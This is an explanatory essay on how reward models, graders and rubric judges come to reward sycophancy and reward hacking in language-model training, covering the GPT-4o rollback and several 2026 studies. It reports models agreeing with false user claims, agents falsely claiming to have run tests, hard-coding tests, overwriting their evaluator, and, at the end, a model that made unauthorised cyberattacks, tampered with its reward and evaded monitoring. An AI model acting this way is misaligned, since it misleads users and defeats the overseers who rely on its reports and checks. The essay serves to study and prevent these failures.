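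The sycophantic reply scored higher than the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions, so the clean reply's pair share was 5%. The helpful correction usually beat the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time, which gives a pair share of 55%.

The better-known 95% figure is weaker evidence about sycophancy than the 45% figure, because the bare corrections offered no explanation and the preference model may have scored them lower for being unhelpful. The 45% figure compares two full replies, but it comes from a deliberately hard test. Each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a similar preference model, so ordinary sycophantic episodes would probably do worse. The hardest level also includes some claims that look contested rather than false, such as that keto diets are safe and effective for weight loss.

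Five crowd-workers without internet access judged each pair of sycophantic and helpful replies. They tended to choose the helpful correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so their mistakes suggest that non-expert raters will sometimes reward a persuasive falsehood even when they are not the ones being flattered.

Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of optimising a model against these scores by using best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured three forms of sycophancy: praising a text more when the user likes it, changing an answer to fit the user's suggestion, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. For comparison, they made a "non-sycophantic" preference model by prefacing each conversation with a short exchange in which the user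 asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them.

With N up to 32, the Claude 2 preference model consistently selected more sycophantic responses than the non-sycophantic version. But its selections still showed less of two of the three forms of sycophancy (changed answers and repeated mistakes) than responses taken at random. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased praise and repeated mistakes increased. In another training run with a different preference model, biased praise and changed answers increased, while repeated mistakes showed no clear trend.

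Another test applied best-of-N selection to a model instructed to defend misconceptions. On the hardest misconceptions, the best of 4,096 responses under the Claude 2 preference model was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A scorer that always preferred a truthful response would have reduced this to about 25%, presumably because no truthful response was available in the remaining cases. So the preference model reduced sycophancy, but it often selected a sycophantic response when a truthful one was available.

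Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed to it. Sharma and colleagues argue that a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have removed it during reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but even a reward that penalises sycophancy can fail to remove it if few training prompts contain a mistaken user, and they did not report how many did.

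### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues set out when training on a reward makes sycophancy more common. They consider only prompts in which the user's claim is false, and sort the responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. RLHF, in their title, stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The argument goes as follows:

1. Training maximises reward while penalising drift from the base model. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the response's reward, and a larger β means stronger optimisation.
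2. Let p be the share of the base model's responses that agree with the user. Let M₁ be the average of e^(βr) over agreeing responses, M₀ the average over correcting responses and Z the average over all responses. Then the change in the rate of agreement is p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z.
3. When β is small, e^(βr) is about 1 + βr. The change is then about β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting).

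The last bracket is the reward margin with its sign reversed, so under weak optimisation, sycophancy grows on a prompt exactly when its reward margin is negative. This is the same rule that the Price equation gave for a single update.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), there is little sycophancy to amplify when the base model is sure of the answer, and more when it is uncertain. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, 56.1% of Qwen's initially uncertain answers and 39.8% of Doubao's changed to the user's wrong answer when the models used reasoning.

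Under strong optimisation, the average reward is not enough to predict whether agreement will rise, because e^(βr) gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% score 5, so that corrections average 0.5. If the base model agrees half the time, agreement rises to 51% at β = 0.1 but falls to 15% at β = 1, where the few high-scoring corrections get most of the weight. Similarly, a few high-scoring sycophantic responses could increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average.

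If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the mean reward for agreeing minus the mean reward for correcting equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. Counting how often raters chose the agreeing response may give the wrong sign for this difference. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine tenths of comparisons and 1% of the time in the rest, where the agreement is outrageous. They then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the reward model learns a slight penalty for agreeing.

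### Testing the argument

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models on trivia questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses instructed to support the user had the higher mean reward. This share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

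They then divided the prompts by the sign of this difference and applied best-of-N selection to another model's responses. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This match is unsurprising because the same reward model measured the difference and selected the responses, but the test does show that the sign carried over from one model's responses to another's.

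The experiments leave some doubt about the 30–40% figure. The instructions changed the style of the responses as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also do not seem to contain a false claim. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and in one sample prompt the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue. Even by this figure, correction scored higher on most prompts, so whether sycophancy rises overall depends on how large the reward differences are as well as which answer they favour. An openly available model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before, which fits the theory, but the comparison does not show that the reward was the cause.

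### A penalty that stops the increase

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = (1/β) × log(M₁ / M₀)

or zero if that is negative. Of all the trained models that are no more sycophantic than the base model, this penalty gives the one closest to what training would otherwise have produced. If every agreeing response scores 1.2 and every correction scores 1.0, λ is 0.2, which makes the scoring neutral.

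Neutral scoring stops sycophancy from growing, but removing the sycophancy already in the base model takes a larger penalty. Any such penalty also needs a detector for agreement with false claims, and training may favour answers the detector misses, such as those that replace open agreement with selective framing. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction, though they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

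*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proposes replacing the reward with one based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that favours answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If the other responses in a large group are honest, a sycophantic response has a lower expected reward than an honest one. This guarantee does not cover groups in which most responses are already sycophantic.

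### When the user's claim is valid

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked whether raters reward agreement in general or mainly when the user's view has merit. They examined three human preference datasets. HH-RLHF comes from crowd-workers who imagined they had written the request, Chatbot Arena from visitors to a public site who compare models, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries who chose among four responses.

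A language model graded 41,783 conversations that contained at least one user claim. It gave each claim a label such as valid, invalid, contested or unsupported, then rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. Positive numbers mean raters favoured agreement, so the sign convention is the opposite of the reward margin's.

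| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

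Much of the overall preference for agreement comes from valid claims, where agreement is right. But Chatbot Arena voters also strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims. HH-RLHF raters favoured it slightly, and Community Alignment annotators leaned against it.

A simpler measure gives similar results. Preferred responses were more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were less likely to contain inappropriate pushback (a challenge to a valid claim), by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. Raters' dislike of inappropriate pushback was therefore at least as visible as their liking for inappropriate agreement.

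The smaller cells are uncertain. Among Community Alignment's annotators in the United States, the figure for invalid factual claims was +10.1, which seems to contradict the dataset's good record. But this figure rests on only 375 pairs, which would give a 95% interval of about ±7 points even if the pairs were independent. They are not, because each chosen response appears in three pairs. Two other graders confirmed that the overall figures were positive, but the graders had only fair to moderate agreement on which response in a pair was more agreeable. The validity label describes the worst claim in a conversation, so a response in the invalid row may be agreeing with something else the user said.

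### Where the two accounts disagree

Shapira and colleagues scored responses with reward models, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied human choices and did not train anything on them. One paper used responses written to agree or disagree as clearly as possible, and the other used ordinary responses, which were often equally agreeable. The two results are compatible. The theory describes what follows if the margin on false claims is negative, and the data suggest that whether it is negative depends on who rates the answers and what the claims are about.

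The papers come closest to disagreeing over whether raters must favour agreement with false claims before a reward model does. In the idealised theory, the reward model learns a separate and exact score for every response to every prompt, so it can only learn to favour agreement with false claims from raters' choices about those claims. A real reward model has to generalise. If most claims in its data are valid, it may learn that agreement is good and apply this to false claims that it cannot check. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, which would explain how raters' preference for agreement could be weak or justified while reward models still favour sycophancy on a third of trivia prompts.

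Neither group tested this directly. One could train reward models on versions of the same data with different shares of valid claims, then compare their margins on false claims. Until someone does, developers should measure the reward model itself rather than assume that a clean preference dataset produces a clean reward model.

Written rubrics can introduce the same bias without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid correcting users even when they are wrong. For each of 20 values, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the copies trained towards the values and 36.9% in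 the copies trained towards their opposites, and the difference was in the same direction for all 20 pairs. The average difference had been only 0.3 points at step 10 and 1.1 points at step 250, so a short trial run could easily have missed it. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. When they tested 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

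### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released and withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the model had become overly supportive but disingenuous, and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates the post to 29 April. OpenAI's second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had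 looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

This could happen when the reward is a weighted sum of a primary signal and a feedback signal. Suppose the primary signal scores candid replies 0.3 higher than flattering ones, and the feedback signal scores them 0.5 lower. If feedback has 20% of the weight, candid replies earn 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 more reward than flattering ones. At 40%, the difference is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.02, so training favours flattery even though the primary signal has not changed.

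OpenAI had several checks in place before the launch:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of capability and behaviour | Results looked generally good |
| Small trials with real users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said the model felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Focused mostly on harm by malicious users |

OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and had not listed it among the things expert testers should look for. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company launched the update based on the user trials and later called this the wrong decision.

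The user trials were poorly suited to catching this fault because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward signal. If users rate flattery highly, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in such a trial.

Neither post compares rewards. OpenAI did not publish the margin for the feedback signal, its weight in the total reward or an experiment that removed it, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. It did compare scores from a single reward signal a year later, in the goblin investigation. The feedback signal is a likely cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy, but the public evidence does not show how much it contributed.

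OpenAI also said that user memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. A developer whose product uses such profiles should include them in the test prompts, because a reward measured without them may not reflect what happens in use.

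### A test with three prompts

A developer can check a reward model for sycophancy by asking one question in three ways. The first version contains only the question, "What is the capital of Australia?" In the second, the user adds "I think it's Canberra", which is true. In the third, the user adds "I think it's Sydney", which is false. The developer writes one reply that gives Canberra and one that gives Sydney, similar in length and tone, and scores both replies after each prompt. Here are some made-up scores:

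| User's claim | Canberra reply | Sydney reply | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.8 |
| True | 2.4 | 0.9 | +1.5 |
| False | 1.5 | 1.7 | −0.2 |

Each margin is the score of the correct reply minus the score of the wrong one. Only the third is a reward margin for sycophancy, because it is the only one in which the wrong reply agrees with the user, but the other two help explain it. Using the same two replies for all three margins avoids the differences in style that affected the trivia experiment.

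Without a claim, the reward model favours the right answer by 0.8. The user's false suggestion shifts the margin by a full point, which is enough to reverse it. Other patterns would call for different conclusions:

| True | Absent | False | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | The user's claim does not affect the reward |
| +1.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 | The reward favours agreement, but correctness matters more |
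| +1.5 | +0.8 | −0.2 | The reward favours sycophancy |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | The reward model has the fact wrong |
| +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.2 | The reward favours contradicting the user |

A developer who tested only the false claim would mistake the fourth pattern for sycophancy. Fixing it requires better factual supervision rather than a penalty for agreeing with users. The fifth pattern could appear after a developer penalises agreement too heavily. The reward model then looks excellent on false claims, but its reward for confirming a true claim has halved.

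Under the second pattern, the model being trained may still learn a general habit of agreeing if it cannot tell true claims from false ones, as it did with the arithmetic hints. If 80% of the claims in training are true, agreeing gets on average 0.8 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78 more reward than disagreeing. Even under the first pattern, the average advantage is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48. In such cases, changing the mix of prompts may help more than changing the reward model.

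The test needs a few hundred questions, since one is weak evidence, and some should have a tempting wrong answer. Sharma and colleagues found that the problem was worst on the hardest misconceptions, which an average over mostly easy questions would hide. The developer should therefore report both the average margin and the share of questions with a negative margin on the false claim, and resample whole questions to get a confidence interval. A fourth prompt, in which a website rather than the user names Sydney, tests whether it matters that the claim comes from the user. If the margin falls just as far, the reward model is probably favouring any claim in the prompt.

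The fixed replies show how the reward model responds to a claim, but they leave out the compliments and reassurance that a trained model might produce, so the developer should also compute the margin on logged episodes whose prompts contain false claims. For opinions and creative work, where there is no true answer, the test can use Sharma and colleagues' method for feedback. The user submits the same essay three times, saying "I wrote this", "I did not write this" or nothing about the author, and the developer scores a candid review and a flattering one each time. The essay is the same, so if the candid review's score falls relative to the flattering one's only when the user claims authorship, the reward favours flattery.

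## Graders that miss or reward plausible-looking hacks

Test suites and rubrics can also fail to penalise an undesired behaviour, even though they don't learn from raters' choices as reward models do. Suppose a coding agent claims to have run the tests when it didn't, and its code happens to work. A grader that checks only the finished code doesn't detect the false claim, so it gives the agent the same full marks as one that did run the tests.

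Suppose an agent can't solve its task, so it special-cases the tests. The grader wrongly counts the hack as a success and gives it full marks, while an honest attempt that solves half the problem gets nothing.

### Telling a blind grader from a fooled one

To distinguish the two, a developer needs a second measure of whether each episode really completed the task, such as hidden tests or a careful reader. Sorting the episodes by that measure shows where the training grader goes wrong. These scores are made up:

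| Episodes | Blind grader | Fooled grader |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, task completed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Flagged, task completed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clean, task not completed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Flagged, task not completed | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The blind grader gives episodes with the same outcome the same reward, regardless of conduct. It still discourages misconduct that makes episodes succeed less often and encourages misconduct that makes them succeed more often. If 50% of clean episodes and 40% of flagged ones complete the task, the clean mean is 0.55 and the flagged mean is 0.46, so the reward margin is +0.09. If 60% of flagged episodes complete it, the margin is −0.09.

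With the fooled grader and a 40% success rate, the mean reward for flagged episodes is 0.94 and the margin is −0.39. Hidden tests would fix most of this by stopping the hack from passing. They would not penalise an agent that lies about its testing and then submits working code, so the reward also has to take conduct into account.

### Why hacks win on hard tasks

For example, a task might ask for a function that counts the working days between two dates and provide three visible tests. In a group of eight episodes, seven might be honest attempts and one might hard-code the three expected answers. An episode earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

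| Task | Honest attempts that pass | Reward margin | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 of 7 | −0.14 | +0.38 |
| Hard | 1 of 7 | −0.86 | +1.73 |
| Impossible | 0 of 7 | −1.00 | +2.65 |

A mistake in the tests could make the task impossible. If the instructions say not to count public holidays as working days but one test counts one, no function that follows the instructions can pass all three tests, and the update reinforces only the hack. Partial credit for passing two tests would reduce the hack's reward advantage but not remove it, because the hack passes all three.

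*It's Just a Small Weapon* used ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that deliberately makes graders reward hacks by changing tests so that they contradict the task. Any episode that passes must have hacked or special-cased the tests, so a developer can flag hacks on these tasks without a monitor.

The grader doesn't have to be fooled every time. Let a be the chance that it accepts a hack and q the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. If the grader makes no other mistakes, then

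reward margin = q − a

A grader that catches 95% of hacks has a = 0.05. On tasks that honest attempts solve half the time, the margin is +0.45, so honest attempts get more reward on average than hacks. On tasks they solve one time in fifty, the margin is −0.03, so hacks get more. On impossible tasks, q is zero, so any hack that the grader sometimes accepts gets more reward on average than an honest attempt. The developer therefore needs separate margins for hard tasks, where pooling can also reverse the sign.

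*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors by automatic graders and describes an experiment that fits this pattern. The model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its early attempts failed and it largely stopped trying, but it later resumed hacking and succeeded, most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking in 99.9% of episodes and solving 1.2% of the problems.

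### Why a low error rate can mislead

Developers often describe a grader by its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. If the errors are random, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds the average for a wrong one by

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

With rates of 10% and 20%, J is 0.7, so the grader preserves 70% of the difference. Some models can learn from much noisier rewards than this. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without the errors. However, a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed.

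Hacks produce systematic grading errors. Suppose a grader accepts 1% of ordinary wrong answers and 90% of hacks, and hacks make up 1% of wrong answers. Its overall false-positive rate is 1.9%, and if it accepts every correct answer, J is 0.98. But if honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, clean episodes average a reward of 0.11 and hacks average 0.90, a margin of −0.79. Training then makes the hack more common, which raises the false-positive rate.

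*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested the effect of planting errors in a grader for arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% after training with a correct grader. When the grader also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

The paper attributes such differences to how common a pattern is at the start and to its "conditional advantage", which measures how well outputs containing the pattern do under the true reward. A common pattern that usually accompanies wrong answers leads to collapse, because rewarding it reinforces bad work. If the pattern usually accompanies correct answers, the model keeps doing some of the task and accuracy tends to level off. A developer can make a similar comparison by calculating the margin twice on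 the same episodes, once with the training reward and once with a trusted measure of success.

Some leaks in real graders are fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that accidentally accept some incorrect programs. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the leak inflated training reward by about eight points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems, and the model didn't exploit it more over 800 steps. A test that happens to miss an ordinary bug is hard to exploit on purpose because the gaps differ from task to task.

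Language-model judges can have weaknesses that a model can exploit on every task. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge tended to accept responses that began like reasoning. By the end of the run, 94% of the model's outputs were only the words "Thought Process:" with no answer.

A developer can look for such weaknesses before training by giving the grader work known to be wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) did this with automatically generated cases. A buggy test-based grader accepted 55.7% of the incorrect programs, and a strict one accepted none. Such tests show which hacks would score well, but not whether a model will discover them.

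### Rewarding both success and conduct

The best evidence on graders that miss hacks comes from terminal agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) began by cataloguing the mistakes of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, in 2,017 task environments. One language model marked steps that made failure more likely, and another sorted them into types. Eight types accounted for 52.1% of the 12,746 marked steps. The most common type was false claims about tests.

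The agent earned a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it had behaved. Tian and colleagues point out that an agent may declare success without checking its work. If its first attempt happens to be right, the reward reinforces the unchecked claim along with the rest of the episode.

Their method, MiRL, changes the starting point of training episodes as well as the reward:

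1. Find a point in an earlier episode just before the model misbehaved.
2. Recreate the state of the computer at that point by running the earlier commands again, and discard the case if any output differs. This left 219 of 640 starting points, from 189 environments.
3. Let the model continue from there 16 times.
4. Ask a judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, whether the next five steps avoid the particular misbehaviour.
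5. Give a reward of 1 only if the episode avoids the misbehaviour and passes the tests.

If the judge is right, a flagged episode always earns 0, so the reward margin equals the pass rate of clean episodes. For example, if clean episodes pass the tests 30% of the time and flagged ones 35%, the margin is −0.05 with the tests alone and +0.30 with the combined reward.

On impossible tasks the combined reward gives a margin of zero, so hacking no longer increases reward, but an honest failure still scores the same as a dishonest one. Requiring both conditions also makes reward rarer. In 42.2% of MiRL's groups every episode scored zero, so the model learned nothing from those groups.

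Tian and colleagues compared MiRL with three other methods, each trained on 189 randomly chosen environments. TMax-189 follows the existing TMax recipe and rewards only passing the tests. PivotRL trains on selected single steps and mainly uses a language model to judge them. RaR+ combines the test result with a rubric score for the whole episode.

| Method | Score on Terminal-Bench Lite | Groups with only zero rewards |
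|---|---|---|
| TMax-189 | 43.4% | 27.3% |
| PivotRL | 47.2% | 25.3% |
| RaR+ | 47.6% | 0.13% |
| MiRL | 51.8% | 42.2% |

TMax-4B, a released model trained with a pool of 14,600 environments, scored 47.4% on the same benchmark. MiRL used 35% as many episodes. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, MiRL scored 21.3% and TMax-4B scored 20.6%.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward, since the methods also differ in their environments and starting points. In a separate test with both held fixed, adding the conduct requirement raised the Terminal-Bench Lite score from 45.3% to 51.8%. But Tian and colleagues trained each version only once, and chose which checkpoint to report partly by its score on this benchmark.

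They also measured how often the trained models repeated four of the misbehaviours from starting points not used in training. MiRL reduced the average rate by 43% according to one judge and 57% according to another. False claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% under the judge used in training and from 29.8% to 11.7% under the other, so the model probably learned more than how to satisfy the training judge.

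TMax-4B learned from a grader that checked only test results, and this corrected some faults but not others. Commands that failed to run fell below 1%. False claims about tests fell only from 26.7% to 22.5% under the first judge and from 29.8% to 28.4% under the second, while printing binary files as text rose from 4.1% to 21.9%. This is probably because a command that doesn't run often causes the task to fail, while a false claim about the tests often makes no difference to the result.

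### A rubric judge with a known weakness

Fooled graders are harder to study, because researchers rarely know an output's true quality or which weakness in the grader the model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a weakness themselves. Their reward was

training reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

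The clean judge scored each response between 0 and 1 using a rubric. A second judge gave a bonus of 1 if the response had a chosen feature and 0 if not. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, praise for the response itself, and a specific output format. Eight runs trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on each of two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions.

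The clean judge is called clean only because it gives no bonus for the chosen feature. It runs on the same language model as the biased judge and may have weaknesses of its own. To validate it, two of the researchers graded responses from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps using the same rubrics. The mean absolute difference between their scores and the judge's was 0.095.

This average error is small compared with a bonus of 0.5, so the clean judge is accurate enough to show a large divergence. Its scores would be less convincing evidence for a margin of 0.05. The average error also doesn't show whether the judge was too generous to responses with the feature. Comparing human and automatic scores separately for flagged and clean responses would show this.

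Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step when the training reward had clearly separated from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. For the first 60 steps, the odds ratio in the table compares the odds of the feature in responses that did the task well with the odds in responses that did not.

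| Dataset | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Output format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | | Not observed |
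| HealthBench | Output format | | Not observed |

In the six runs with hacking, the training reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. But the reward probably favoured the feature from the first step in all eight runs. The bonus raises the feature's margin by 0.5, so the clean judge would have to score responses without the feature more than half a point higher to outweigh it.

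The formula in the second section predicts this delay for a rare behaviour. Wang and colleagues think rarity also explains the two runs without hacking.

Judging by the odds ratios, features that accompanied good work also tended to spread earlier, perhaps because the clean score helped reinforce them. With only six runs, it is hard to separate this effect from that of how common each feature was at the start.

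A larger bonus made hacking start earlier, but not in proportion. Raising the bonus's weight from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start of hacking from step 133 to step 70 for particular words on HealthBench, and from step 316 to step 262 for the output format on VerInstruct. This is consistent with GRPO dividing by the standard deviation, which dampens the effect of a larger bonus.

Hacking also kept the models from learning some of what they should have. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model to compare responses, the model trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 and the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences the hacks exploited.

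In a real run, the developer usually doesn't know which feature to flag. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches the training logs for one, without access to the clean score. It compares high-scoring responses from early and late in training, proposes a feature that may have spread, and measures how common that feature was at the steps in between. The better version of the agent detected hacking in all six runs and was off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three. The same search could find a feature to flag for a reward check, although the features in these runs were more obvious than many real hacks.

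### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied weaknesses that nobody had planted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and a language model judged which ones the response met. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. As a reference, three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

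The exploitation rate, measured every 25 steps, was the share by weight of the training judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. Under the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. Under the strong judge, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Counting only unanimous rejections makes these figures conservative, though the panel's models may share some of the training judge's mistakes.

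Testing the judges before training could not have revealed the increase. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria. This figure isn't directly comparable with the exploitation rate because their denominators differ, but it stays fixed, while the exploitation rate grows as the model learns what the judge will accept.

The judges mistakenly gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the response implied but never made, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same. In the medical run with the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the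 end.

But training with a strong judge did not guarantee good responses. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's response to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's response on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, training with the strong judge raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

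The rubrics plausibly explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A longer response meets more of these criteria even if some of what it adds is wrong. The weak judge wrongly marked criteria as met. The strong judge mostly applied the criteria correctly, but under these rubrics errors and padding still barely lowered the reward.

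If the panel rejects what the training judge credited, the developer needs a better judge. If the panel agrees with the judge when using the rubric but prefers the clean episodes without it, the developer needs to change the rubric.

A stronger judge can also be wrong, and a constant difference between two judges may only mean that one is more generous. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades the same responses with both judges every 20 steps and checks whether the gap widens. It also records the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. A developer checking reward can compare the judges' margins in the same way. The margin cancels out constant leniency towards all responses but still reflects any extra leniency towards flagged episodes.

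### What follows when training rewards hacks

The immediate consequence is more hacking, even in a model trained not to hack. *It's Just a Small Weapon* gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded hacks.

The hack rate on impossible programming tasks rose from 3% to 38% in the model without the rules. The models with the rules also learned to hack, but on simple written tasks unlike those used in training, they hacked about half as often as the model without them, so some of the effect of the earlier training persisted.

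The researchers also tried rewarding both rule-following and hacking in the same run. About a quarter of each training step consisted of questions about the rules, and a judge rewarded answers that followed them. This did not reduce hacking on the coding tasks. The questions were short conversations that the model could easily distinguish from programming work, so it could follow the rules in conversations and still break them when coding. A positive margin on conversations therefore doesn't show that a negative margin on coding tasks will do little harm.

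In another experiment, training rewarded answers to harmful requests written as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model answered 82% of new requests of this kind, compared with 60% for the models with rules. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same, so the rules slowed the change that the reward favoured but did not prevent it.

Training against hacking may also make later hacks harder to flag. *It's Just a Small Weapon* tested the three monitors with thresholds set to give false alarms on 2% of honest episodes. On one set of software tasks, all three caught a smaller share of hacks by the models with rules. These models seemed to hack on tasks where hacks were harder to detect.

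It is less clear whether rewarded hacking leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that other kinds of misalignment increased when models began to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to hack. Models trained with prompts that described hacking as acceptable showed about as little misalignment as models that never hacked. The effect of a reward may therefore depend on how training presents the behaviour as well as on the score.

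The most serious results come from Anthropic, where Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, 2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It appeared willing to do this to succeed at the current task, and the researchers found no evidence that it sought to preserve itself or gain reward beyond the episode.

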